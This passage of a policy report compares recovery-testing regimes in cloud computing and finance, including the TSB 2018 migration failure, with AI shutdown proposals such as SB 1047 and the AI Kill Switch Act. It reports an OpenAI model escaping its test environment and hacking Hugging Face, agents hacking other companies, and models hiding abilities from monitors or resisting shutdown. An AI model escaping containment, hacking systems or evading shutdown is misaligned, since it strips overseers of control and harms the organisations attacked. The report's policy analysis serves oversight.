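Much of the delay came from a system that manages the physical servers and relies on DynamoDB. It checks in with each server every few minutes, and customers can't start new virtual machines on a server whose check-in has lapsed. During the outage these check-ins lapsed. When DynamoDB returned, the system tried to renew so many check-ins at once that the attempts timed out before they could finish, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. After trying several remedies, engineers limited the incoming work and restarted selected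 machines, which cleared the queue by 5:28 a.m. A backlog of network updates then caused further faults.

AWS's support centre switched to its backup in another region as planned, but a system that supplied account information began to return invalid answers, which blocked legitimate users. The designers had prepared for that system to return no answer, but not an invalid one. Netflix's experiment with the failed service had a similar gap.

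Other AWS services already depended on DynamoDB in 2015, when its failure in the same region disrupted more than 20 of them. But AWS had no rehearsed way to recover the server-management system after a long interruption. A small test might not have revealed the problem, because the queue became unmanageable only when a very large number of servers needed attention at once. AWS has promised new tests of this recovery process.

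### What insiders find and outsiders rarely see

Google's emergency spending procedure was documented, so it would probably have satisfied an auditor, but the exercise showed that the people who needed it did not know where it was. Outside audits of recovery plans, which are common in finance, can include live tests, but an outsider seldom has the authority or knowledge to disconnect a working data centre every week. Insiders also miss problems when they rely on records alone. Veeraraghavan and colleagues found that live drills revealed dependencies between services more reliably than analysing logs and traffic records.

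Staff also have less reason to hide a failure if the company treats it as a fault to fix. *Weathering the Unexpected* stresses that managers should not reprimand people for what a test reveals. In a regulator's exercise, by contrast, a failure can lead to a formal finding or a penalty.

The same privacy makes the results hard to check. Both groups of Netflix engineers published graphs with the scale removed to protect company information. AWS commits to publishing a summary after any outage that meets certain severity thresholds, but this commitment doesn't cover its tests. The secrecy is understandable, since a list of failed tests could help an attacker.

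Outsiders can learn little even about a very public failure. The APNIC opinion article *Learning from Facebook's mistakes* (2021) called Facebook's first statement on its outage uninformative and relied instead on what Cloudflare had observed from outside. When Communications of the ACM later asked about the faulty audit tool, Facebook declined to add anything to its blog post.

Companies could reveal more without publishing their weaknesses. They could report how many drills they ran, how many they stopped early, how long recovery took and what share of services they exempted. They could also let an independent observer choose the data centre and the hour for one of their regular drills, and watch it. This would add little to the cost of the drill.

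## Disaster-recovery audits and supervised tests in finance

Technology firms that deliberately break their own systems rarely have to show outsiders the results. Banks and stock exchanges have to show more, because a long failure could stop people from paying rent or selling shares. They undergo ordinary audits of disaster recovery, the work of restoring computer systems after a serious failure. The law also requires them to run tests, which for some banks include simulated attacks on systems in daily use.

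### What an auditor looks at

An auditor usually starts with two targets that the organisation sets for itself. The recovery time objective is the longest a system may stay down. The recovery point objective is the most data the organisation is willing to lose, measured in time. If a bank backs up a database at midnight and the database fails at 11 a.m., the bank loses 11 hours of transactions. The auditor can therefore tell from the backup schedule alone that nightly backups can't meet a recovery point objective of four hours.

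Restoration records show whether anyone has restored a working system from a backup, and how quickly. If a database holds 20 terabytes and staff have never restored more than 2 terabytes an hour, a full restoration would take about ten hours, far longer than a four-hour recovery time objective allows. Restoring a few sample files shows that the backup is readable but gives little indication of how long the rest would take.

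The auditor also reads reports on failover tests, in which staff move a service from its main system to a standby. The reported recovery time depends on when timing started. A report might give three hours, counted from the order to switch, but in a real failure staff could first spend two hours finding the fault and deciding what to do. In a planned test, staff can also shut the main system down cleanly and check that the standby has the latest data.

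Finally, the auditor checks corrective actions. Each problem from an earlier test should have an owner, a deadline and preferably a retest. If a problem was closed without a retest, the auditor can tell from the record only that someone considered it solved.

### SOC 2 reports and ISO 22301 certificates

Customers seldom see these records. They often rely instead on a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a service provider's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year.

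A provider chooses which of five categories its SOC 2 report covers, and only security is compulsory. A cloud company can therefore have a clean report that leaves out availability, the category that includes recovery. If the report covers availability, the auditor checks that the company tests its recovery plan, typically by examining the records of a test. The auditor's opinion covers controls in the past and doesn't guarantee that the next failover will work.

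ISO 22301 is an international standard for managing business continuity. A certificate shows that an organisation has a system for analysing the effects of a disruption, planning for them, running exercises and correcting weaknesses. It normally lasts three years, with yearly audits in between. The standard does not set a recovery time, so a company that aims to recover in two days can hold the same certificate as one that aims to recover in an hour.

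In both cases, the organisation under audit chooses and pays the auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did before the reform. A SOC 2 Type 2 report at least lists the auditor's tests and any exceptions, so a careful customer can learn more from it than from a certificate on a website.

### Rules that require tests

Financial regulators go further and require firms to test whether they could recover from a disaster or withstand an attack. The main American, British and European rules differ in who runs the test and how much the regulator learns from it.

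| Rule | Who tests | How often | Who sees the result | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation SCI (United States) | Exchanges and clearing houses, with selected members | At least every 12 months | Participants; the regulator receives a yearly review of each exchange's systems | Enforcement action by the regulator |
| Impact tolerances (United Kingdom) | The firm itself | Yearly assessment | The firm's board, and regulators when they review the assessment | Fines on the firm or its senior managers |
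| Digital Operational Resilience Act, general tests (EU) | Independent testers, who may be the firm's own staff | At least yearly for important systems | The firm's management and, on request, its supervisor | Penalties under national law |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act, simulated attacks (EU) | Outside specialists, for the largest banks | At least every three years unless the supervisor changes this | The firm; its supervisor receives a summary | A repeat test or no attestation, besides national penalties |

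Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity), a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, requires plans designed to restore critical market systems within two hours of a wide-scale disruption. Deloitte's *Regulation SCI* also lists regular tests of backup systems among the required policies. But an exchange that restarts at its backup site has no market if brokers can't connect to it. Each exchange must therefore designate the members it would need, at a minimum, for a fair and orderly market and make them take part in the tests, according to CustomsMobile's *SCI entity business continuity and disaster recovery plans testing requirements*.

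The exchanges coordinate these tests through SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association. SIFMA's *RegSCI PlayBook* (2023) includes a standard test script and success criteria, so participants know beforehand what they will have to do. The 2020 test took place on a Saturday, when the markets were closed. Markets Media's *SIFMA* (2020) reports that SIFMA's president called it successful. SIFMA represents many of the firms that took part, so its verdict is close to a self-report. The test is still useful because it would reveal problems such as a wrong network address or an expired password at a broker.

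In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority's *Operational resilience* (2026) defines an impact tolerance as the longest an important service can be disrupted before the disruption could cause intolerable harm to customers or threaten the financial system. The tolerance can also include measures other than time, such as the number of customers affected. Unlike a recovery time objective, which applies to a system, an impact tolerance applies to everything the service needs. A bank could restore its payments database in three hours and still breach its tolerance because its call centre could not open.

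Firms had until 31 March 2025 to map what each service depends on and test whether they could stay within tolerance in "severe but plausible" disruptions. Firms choose the scenarios and write the assessments themselves. After the deadline, a firm that knows about a weakness and does not address it risks being found non-compliant, according to a legal article on JD Supra.

### Simulated attacks on working banks

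The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025. Its most demanding test is threat-led penetration testing, in which hired specialists imitate real attackers' methods. The act requires them to attack the live systems behind a firm's important services, according to its text on EUR-Lex.

The European Central Bank (ECB)'s *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) explains how supervised tests work at the large banks the ECB oversees. An outside intelligence firm first studies who might attack the bank and how. A "red team" then uses this research to plan and carry out a simulated attack. The bank's defenders, the "blue team", are not told that a test is under way, while a small control team inside the bank manages the risks. A test manager appointed by the ECB checks whether the bank follows the rules. If it does not, the ECB can end the test and order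 a new one.

The test is unannounced and an outsider observes it, a combination that American black-start rules and nuclear exercises do not provide. The bank still hires the attackers and proposes which services they will target, but the supervisor must approve the scope. Large banks must always use external testers. Other firms can use their own staff for two tests out of three, so if they test only as often as required, they might bring in outside attackers once every nine years.

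The supervisor receives a summary of the findings and the bank's plan for fixing them, then issues an attestation that the test followed the rules. A bank whose defences failed badly would still get one if it ran the test properly. This is sensible because banks would otherwise have a reason to hire weak attackers, but a customer could easily mistake the attestation for a pass.

A penetration test is also a better check of whether a bank can detect and stop an attack than of whether it can recover from one, because the testers can't destroy the bank's data to see whether it can be restored. Separate rules cover recovery. Springlex's *Article 25 Testing of the ICT business continuity plans* lists scenarios in which most firms must switch from their main systems to backups, and requires tests that challenge the assumptions behind the plan. Firms run these tests themselves.

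DORA also gives European authorities power over technology suppliers that they designate as critical, such as large cloud companies. A supplier that refuses to provide information or allow an inspection faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. The maximum total is about 0.5% of its annual turnover. The penalty doesn't apply to a supplier that cooperates but rejects the authorities' recommendations. As a last resort, national authorities can make financial firms stop using such a supplier.

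### TSB's assurances before its 2018 migration

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, had extensive written assurance before one of the country's worst banking failures. It had split from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but still rented Lloyds' computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought it in 2015 and planned to move TSB to a new platform that Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run. Once TSB had moved its customers' data, it would be largely unable to go back.

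TSB's board met on 18 April 2018 to consider a 972-page memo on whether to proceed. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022), the memo contained attestations from each part of the bank and opinions from its risk and audit staff. The technology department attested that SABIS was ready and that the bank could rely on a letter SABIS had sent on 5 April.

The letter was much weaker evidence than that attestation implied. In it, SABIS expressed confidence in the platform while some tests were unfinished, and referred to confirmations from three of its four critical suppliers without attaching them. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) describes the letter and the suppliers' confirmations as partly "statements of good intention or expectation". All but one of the confirmations listed unfinished tasks or tests. TSB did not ask for updated versions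 before the migration or check whether SABIS had examined its suppliers' statements critically. SABIS relied on 85 outside companies and had no experience of managing a large number of British subcontractors.

The board relied on more than letters. TSB (2019) also cites nine successful rehearsals and partial launches, a pilot with more than 1,600 employees, and outside experts who considered the programme's governance rigorous. But the pilot involved about one person for every 3,000 customers, and a review of governance can't show whether a computer system works.

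### What TSB's tests left out

TSB had two data centres running at the same time so key services could continue if one failed. It planned to test both together under heavy load. A few weeks before the migration, its technology staff accepted a proposal from SABIS to test only one. SABIS wanted to avoid interrupting cash machines, which already used the new platform, according to FStech's *TSB publishes damning IT migration review*.

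TSB's staff considered the risk of running the test but not the risk of skipping it. They treated the decision as purely technical and neither documented it nor told the board. The final test report arrived the afternoon before the board met. It mentioned that the test had been skipped for the digital services, but the accompanying summary did not flag this.

TSB's two data centres should have been identical, but parts of their configuration differed. After the migration on the weekend of 20 to 22 April, these differences disrupted internet and mobile banking. Customers turned to the telephone lines and branches, which had faults of their own and could not cope with the extra demand. All 550 branches had problems. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) thought a test of both data centres would probably have exposed the configuration fault. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank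 of England's supervisory arm, said only that TSB had lost an opportunity to find some of the problems.

TSB had also rehearsed for a much smaller crisis than the one it faced. Its exercises assumed that staff would fix any incident within a few days, and its incident guides covered only the first 48 hours. Internal reviews in 2017 had found weaknesses in how the bank would handle incidents, but staff rated the findings as low impact and closed them before the migration. The bank did not return to normal until 10 December. By the following April it had received 225,492 complaints and paid £32.7 million in redress.

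### The review and the fines

TSB's board commissioned the law firm Slaughter and May to investigate. In November 2019 the firm concluded that the platform was not ready for all of TSB's customers and that SABIS was not ready to run it, according to Credit Strategy's *TSB IT system not ready for 2018 migration report finds*. It found that the board had asked some good questions but missed several "common sense challenges". Williams (2019) reported in *TSB board ‘lacked common sense’ in lead-up to IT meltdown* that the firm also criticised the bank's technology chief for failing to warn colleagues about problems after an "ill-judged" assessment.

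The board disputed parts of the review. It blamed the mismatched data centres for much of the disruption and said that the evidence it saw had indicated readiness. Both points can be true. The board could not have found a configuration fault by reading a memo, but it could have asked which planned tests had not taken place.

In December 2022 the FCA fined TSB £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million, according to the Bank of England. The total of £48.65 million would have been £69.5 million without a discount for settling. The PRA later fined the former technology chief, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised its supplier properly, according to FX News Group's *UK regulator fines former Chief Information Officer of TSB Bank*. The fines came more than four years after the failure. They could serve as a warning to other banks, but the regulators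 had not prevented the migration, even though they were in contact with TSB throughout the programme.

### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

The FCA reviewed firms' self-assessments a year after the British deadline and reported good progress overall. But some firms said they could recover from every scenario and gave no evidence that they had tested severe enough ones, according to HFW's *FCA publishes insights and observations on operational resilience a year on*. Others reported few or no weaknesses, with little sign that they had looked for them properly. Covington's *UK operational resilience rules* (2026) adds that some self-assessments were too general for boards to judge the remaining risks.

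These claims are hard to believe, because the FCA thinks many firms would struggle to stay within tolerance after a severe cyberattack or a major supplier's failure. It praised firms that tested scenarios in which they would breach their tolerances. A self-assessment that reports such a breach is probably more trustworthy than one that reports none. The FCA also told firms to consider cloud outages like those of 2025. The AWS outage that October lasted more than 14 hours, so a firm that relied on the affected region and could tolerate only eight hours of disruption would have needed a fallback.

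Euro area supervisors also found weaknesses. In the European Central Bank (2025) review of 105 banks, technology risk had the worst average score of any category, 3.03 on a scale where 4 is worst. In 2024, supervisors looked more closely at outsourcing in ten banks and found deficiencies in business continuity and in plans for leaving a supplier, much as they had in a similar exercise in 2023. Those reviews predate DORA, so they provide a baseline for measuring the act's effects.

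The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) contains the first yearly figures under DORA. Financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, of which 29% began with a failure at a third party. About two thirds caused little or no disruption to customers and transactions, which the authorities took as a sign that firms had often responded well. That may be right, but the firms supplied the data, and they put the cost at zero in almost 40% of the reports even though staff time should count. The figures also exclude about 15% of the incidents because firms had not filed a final report by the following February, and some of those may have been the hardest to resolve.

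The Iberian blackout of April 2025 was a real test of recovery. Backup generators kept the data centres of major banks and insurers running, but many customers still could not pay or bank online because internet connections failed and card terminals lost power. The banks' systems met any reasonable recovery time objective even though their customers lost the service for hours. Impact tolerances are meant to expose this gap.

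Two months earlier, a storage fault had stopped T2, the euro area's system for large payments, for about 10 hours. International principles call for such systems to plan for recovery within two hours. The ECB and the national central banks, which run T2, had a second site and eventually switched to it, but some people received their salaries and pensions late. The authorities called the fault extremely rare, but a standby site should help whatever the cause.

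In February 2026 the European Banking Authority found that national supervisors had made "notable progress" in assessing technology risk but needed further investment, according to Magyar Nemzeti Bank (2026), Hungary's central bank. Supervisors could make better use of the incident reports. Firms already report how long their services were down, so supervisors could compare each figure with the firm's own recovery objective and publish how often firms met it. With thousands of incidents a year, they could soon learn whether recovery times in tests predict recovery times in real failures.

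## Laws and bills that would require an AI shutdown capability

No American law yet requires AI developers to prove that they could shut a model down, whereas large European banks must let hired attackers test their live systems. Lawmakers have proposed such a requirement, popularly known as a kill switch requirement. A kill switch can mean any mechanism that quickly stops or restricts an AI system. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a trade blog post published by Bureau of AI on 23 November 2026, counted three current proposals for emergency shutdowns in California and Congress, none of them enacted. The proposals generally specify what developers must be able to do in more detail than how anyone would check it.

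### SB 1047 and its yearly audit

In August 2024, the California Legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. The bill would have applied mainly to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer would have needed the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", though the bill did not define "promptly".

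A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training, the model itself and all its derivatives, including unmodified copies, but only those the developer controlled. If outsiders had downloaded the model and were running most of the copies on their own machines, the developer could have carried out a full shutdown while those copies kept working.

The legislature made this exclusion deliberately. Open-source programmers worried that the models they downloaded would contain a switch that someone else could use. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection assured them in its June 2024 analysis, *SB 1047*, that the duty applied only to models developers "themselves control". The definition at the time did not fully match this assurance, but the final version added the missing limit.

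The bill would have required each developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The audit would have covered the shutdown duty and everything else in the same section of the bill. The auditor would have had access to unredacted documents and would have had to list any failures to comply. The developer would have had to publish a redacted report and give the state's attorney general the full version on request.

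However, the bill did not require the auditor to watch a shutdown. A state agency was to issue rules for the audits and might have added a live test. Without one, an auditor could have reported that the developer complied after only reading the shutdown procedure and confirming who had authority to use it. The bill was stricter about tests of whether a model could cause a catastrophe, requiring developers to record those tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

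Developers also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, including a "critical failure of technical or administrative controls" that demonstrably increased the risk of catastrophic harm. A failed shutdown drill might have qualified, though the developer would have been the first to judge whether it did.

Companies that operate large computing clusters, such as cloud providers, also had to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run models. This would be the natural backup if a developer could not or would not act. A more obvious gap in the yearly audit was that it did not cover this duty, because the duty was in a different section. Cluster operators only had to keep records and show them to the attorney general on request.

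The penalties also gave developers little reason to look for a hidden fault. The attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, but only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fine for a first violation was $10 million. A developer whose shutdown mechanism was found to be broken before it caused harm or posed an imminent threat would probably have faced nothing worse than a court order to repair it.

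### What SB 53 left out

In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill lacked an empirical analysis of how AI was developing. He convened a group of experts, and in 2025 he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state.

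An earlier draft would have gone slightly further than the enacted law. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) proposed that developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control. The committee stressed that this was "a disclosure requirement only", so a developer could have complied by saying it could not. The committee also wanted yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law requires neither a shutdown capability nor an outside audit.

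GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law as trusting companies to design and disclose their safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. This approach doesn't work for a shutdown capability that the company isn't required to have or describe, though it could work reasonably well for a published risk assessment, which an official can read and question.

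### The AI Kill Switch Act, clause by clause

The main federal bill on shutdown is the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), introduced on 23 July 2026 by Ted Lieu (Democrat, California) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican, Texas). *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) cites two recent events as reasons for the bill. An OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Commerce Department had also used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, and the sponsors considered that law an awkward tool for the purpose.

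**Who must comply.** The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that offer an AI system to others, for example as a hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The computing power used to develop the system must have cost more than $100 million. A company that used a model only internally would be exempt, however dangerous the model was. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year through the director of CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency.

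**What they must be able to do.** Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary must issue a rule requiring companies to maintain the technical capability to:

- stop a model from producing output
- end all users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use
- shut the model down.

The bill doesn't define "shut down", and the list leaves out training, which SB 1047 explicitly covered. The Secretary must also consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing the model or moving essential work to a backup system.

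The bill doesn't require anyone to check the shutdown capability beforehand. It requires no test or witness and sets no maximum time for a shutdown. By contrast, the owner of a black-start generator must at least start it once every three years. If software changes broke a shutdown mechanism once a year on average, an untested mechanism would have an 86% chance of breaking within two years.

The Secretary could try to fill this gap. The bill allows CISA to demand documents and testimony and to open investigations, so the agency could ask a company for the records of its drills. The Secretary might also define "maintain" in the yearly rule to include regular tests. But a future Secretary could choose to do neither. CISA must publish standards for AI shutdown within 180 days, but these are voluntary and not due until three months after the rule.

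A company must report a "covered incident" within 15 days. This can be interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a model hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, a loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage. The definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so a company would not have to report a shutdown drill in which a third of the model's copies kept working.

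The exclusion makes sense because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests and should not have to report every instance. But a shutdown drill tests the company's own equipment and staff, and Congress could easily treat it differently. Some real failures might also go unreported. For example, a company might try to stop a model on its own initiative and miss some servers because of an outdated list, which would be an ordinary mistake rather than interference with the instruction.

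The Hugging Face hack would probably count, though this is debatable because it began in a test. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and the model had left that environment.

Under the bill's emergency clause, the Secretary can order the company to take proportionate action, up to a complete shutdown, only if the Secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred. The incident need not have harmed anyone, but a risk alone is not enough. The clause is therefore narrower than one supporter's description of the bill. The president of Americans for Responsible Innovation praised it for letting the government act on a "credible risk" of catastrophe.

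The company must carry out the order, preserve the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and its operating data, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied.

Once the company confirms that it has carried out the order, the Secretary must verify compliance through an audit, on-site inspection or other forensic review. The audit could show convincingly whether the model had stopped, but it would come too late to help if the model had not. If the company admitted that it could not carry out the order, no audit would be required, although the Secretary could still investigate.

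The maximum penalty is $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, the smallest company covered would lose a year's revenue from the system in 25 days. This gives companies a strong reason to obey a shutdown order, but they couldn't comply if the shutdown mechanism failed.

A company commits no violation if it corrects a technical defect within 30 days of discovering it. This protects companies that test honestly and repair what they find. But the 30-day period begins only at discovery, so it never begins for a company that never tests its shutdown mechanism.

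Outsiders would learn little, because under the bill, freedom of information laws would not cover the non-public information that companies submit. The Secretary must report the incident and the order to Congress, but the report need not include the audit's result.

### Examiners inside the companies

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a federal policy outline, proposes placing independent examiners inside AI companies, much like those at large banks and nuclear plants. It also proposes hazard levels for AI models, with required safeguards for each level. The levels would cover loss of control as well as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

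Such examiners would be well placed to watch a shutdown drill, but the safeguards required at each level would determine whether they did. One of the outline's models is the Department of Energy's set of hazard categories for nuclear facilities. The department's trouble with its own emergency rules shows that good categories alone would not be enough.

### California tries again

Newsom returned to the idea of an AI kill switch in September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents hacked other companies. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported that his order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), dated 18 September, asked for advice on four possible changes to the law. One was a kill switch, with an independent verification organisation to check "on an ongoing basis"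 that it works. Such an organisation is a private body, certified or licensed by the state, that assesses the safety of AI developers or models.

The wording of Newsom's order covers whether the switch works, and reflects the fact that a successful test becomes less informative as the system changes. Neither SB 1047 nor the AI Kill Switch Act goes that far. But the order only requested advice, and CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) pointed out that it did not yet require a shutoff.

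The order also set deadlines for two laws that Newsom had signed earlier that month. SB 813 creates a system for certifying independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry for AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The state must publish its criteria for the verification organisations by 1 May 2027, and the deadline for the registry is 1 December 2027. These laws regulate the organisations and auditors that might verify a kill switch, but the order treats compulsory verification as a possible later amendment. If California required a verified switch early in 2027, it might have no certified organisation to verify it.

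The state published its advice, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies should have to develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models, and the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. A protocol is a written procedure, so an auditor might call it "verified" after only reading it and finding it complete.

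Another recommendation is that developers of large systems should have to demonstrate that they can shut down models in emergencies, according to a CalMatters article republished by Lost Coast Outpost as *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). If legislators mean a live demonstration in front of an outsider, this would be stronger than SB 1047 or the federal bill, neither of which guarantees a witnessed test. Legislators would still have to decide how often the test takes place, whether the developer knows the date and what happens after a failure.

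The recommendations would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and broaden the definition of such an incident. If the new definition included failed shutdown drills, it would close the gap in the federal bill. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". Legislators can propose new bills from 7 December 2026.

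### The auditors now available

Some outside assessors already work inside AI companies under voluntary agreements. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that Anthropic had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

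METR used this freedom to criticise Anthropic in November, when it reported that the company's August risk report had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers. If the results of a shutdown test were redacted in a similar way, the public might learn that the test had succeeded but not how many copies of the model it included.

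These assessors also depend on the companies' goodwill. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the labs will keep working with them. California's report therefore recommends that the state license verification organisations, revoke the licences of those that lose their independence, and consider choosing which organisation assesses each company.

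Having the state assign auditors would copy only part of the Gujarat reform, which also had auditors paid from a central pool. California's recommendations include a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay to auditors, which suggests companies would still pay them directly. The surcharge would fund a public computing cluster, but the money would be better spent on paying the auditors or repeating a sample of their tests.

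The White House has also turned to outside auditors. On 3 December 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire them by the end of the month. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to measure the companies against.

### Where each measure stands

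| Measure | Shutdown duty | Outside check | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Stop training and every copy the developer controls | Yearly audit, with no live test specified | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | None | No compulsory audit | In force |
| AI Kill Switch Act (federal) | Maintain the ability to stop, restrict or shut down a model | Compulsory only after a company confirms it has obeyed an order | Introduced in July 2026, not enacted |
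| Hazard-level framework (federal) | Depends on the standards for each level | Examiners inside companies | Policy outline |
| Executive Order N-9-26 (California) | None, but asks for advice on a kill switch | Asks for advice on continuing verification | In force, binding only state agencies |
| SB 813 (California) | None | Certifies verification organisations | Signed, criteria due by May 2027 |
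| AB 1405 (California) | None | Registers AI auditors | Signed, registry due by December 2027 |
| November report (California) | Demonstrate the ability to shut down models | Independent verification, details to be settled | Recommendations only |
| Agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI | None | Embedded assessors | Voluntary |
| White House agreement | None | Outside auditors by 31 December 2026 | Voluntary |

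### Is a legal mandate a good idea?

The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", because customers will trust developers who can stop their systems. If customer trust were enough of an incentive, developers would build and test good shutdown systems without a law. A better argument for a mandate is that other people would bear much of the harm if a shutdown failed, so developers have too little reason to pay for frequent tests.

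Critics of early regulation argue that there is too little evidence about the risks to know which rules would help. This was a reasonable concern about SB 1047 as a whole, since it would have required developers to predict catastrophes that no model had yet caused. The objection is weaker for shutdown drills, which would produce evidence and would be useful even in an emergency caused by an ordinary software fault.

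Undefined triggers are a more serious problem. Bureau of AI argues that an emergency power is of little use unless people know what evidence triggers it, who can act and whether anyone has tested the procedure. The AI Kill Switch Act's definition of loss of control includes any case in which a model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that could cover a coding assistant that rewrites a file nobody asked it to touch. The requirement that an order be proportionate should prevent a national shutdown over such a mistake, but it would not help an official decide quickly in an unclear case. SB 1047 would have made each developer describe in advance when it would shut a model down. Those triggers could have been more precise than the Act's definition, though developers would have had a reason to set them too high.

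A government could also abuse the power, for instance to punish a company that had criticised it. The federal bill provides some safeguards by requiring the Secretary to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, report to Congress and answer to a federal appeals court. But a company's request for reconsideration doesn't suspend the order, the Secretary can reject it by not answering within five days, and the bill sets no expiry date for orders. A wrongful shutdown could therefore last for months. An automatic expiry date would reduce this risk without weakening the government's response in the first few days.

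The sponsors could reply that the government has already shut down two models under an export law written for a different purpose, and that a power with defined limits is safer. This is partly persuasive, but the bill would not stop a future government from using the export law again.

A law could require developers to demonstrate a shutdown every year without letting any official order a real one, so the risk of abuse is also no reason to reject compulsory tests. A live test would still interrupt service to customers, some of whom may run critical infrastructure. Both SB 1047 and the federal bill require someone to take the risk of disruption into account.

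None of these proposals solves the problem of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer can't recall the copies, and the 2024 committee was right not to require a hidden switch in each one, because a skilled user might remove it and an attacker might exploit it. But if the duty covers only copies the developer controls, a company could reduce its obligations by giving its model away. The AI Kill Switch Act at least directs the Secretary, when updating the definitions, to consider how companies release their weights. Most of the checking for these models would have to happen before release.

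Some people would prefer to rely on voluntary commitments. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed one such commitment from the White House and leading AI companies as a path towards self-regulation, but acknowledged that it left questions open. Voluntary schemes can start sooner and adapt faster than laws. Anthropic and OpenAI admitted their embedded assessors months before California's criteria for verification organisations are due. But a company can withdraw from a voluntary scheme, and it has the strongest reason to withdraw when it expects a bad result.

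British Prime Minister Andy Burnham has called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Business Quarter reported in December 2026 that he thinks international principles should come before the dedicated British AI bill that a parliamentary committee had requested. An agreement among many countries could cover developers that neither Britain nor California can regulate, but it could take years. A country can require shutdown drills from companies under its jurisdiction without waiting for the others.

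## What stopping an AI system has involved so far

AI developers have withdrawn models and paused training runs even without a law that requires shutdown drills. These events are only partial evidence that AI systems can be shut down, because the developers cooperated and the models apparently did not resist. A shutdown would be much harder if the developer could not act, refused to act or did not know that anything was wrong.

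### Where a system can be stopped

An AI model runs on chips in a data centre, and users and other software reach it through accounts and network connections. Someone could interrupt it at any of these points. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) explain in *AI Kill Switches*, an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that the owner of each point has the technical control to carry out a shutdown. That owner may not be the company that built the model.

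*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), ranks the possible responses from monitoring, the mildest, to cutting grid power, the costliest and least precise. Most of the owners and weaknesses listed in the table come from this ranking.

| Where to stop it | Who controls it | What else could stop | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and credentials | Developer or cloud provider | Other work that uses the same accounts | The AI agent has credentials that no human knows about |
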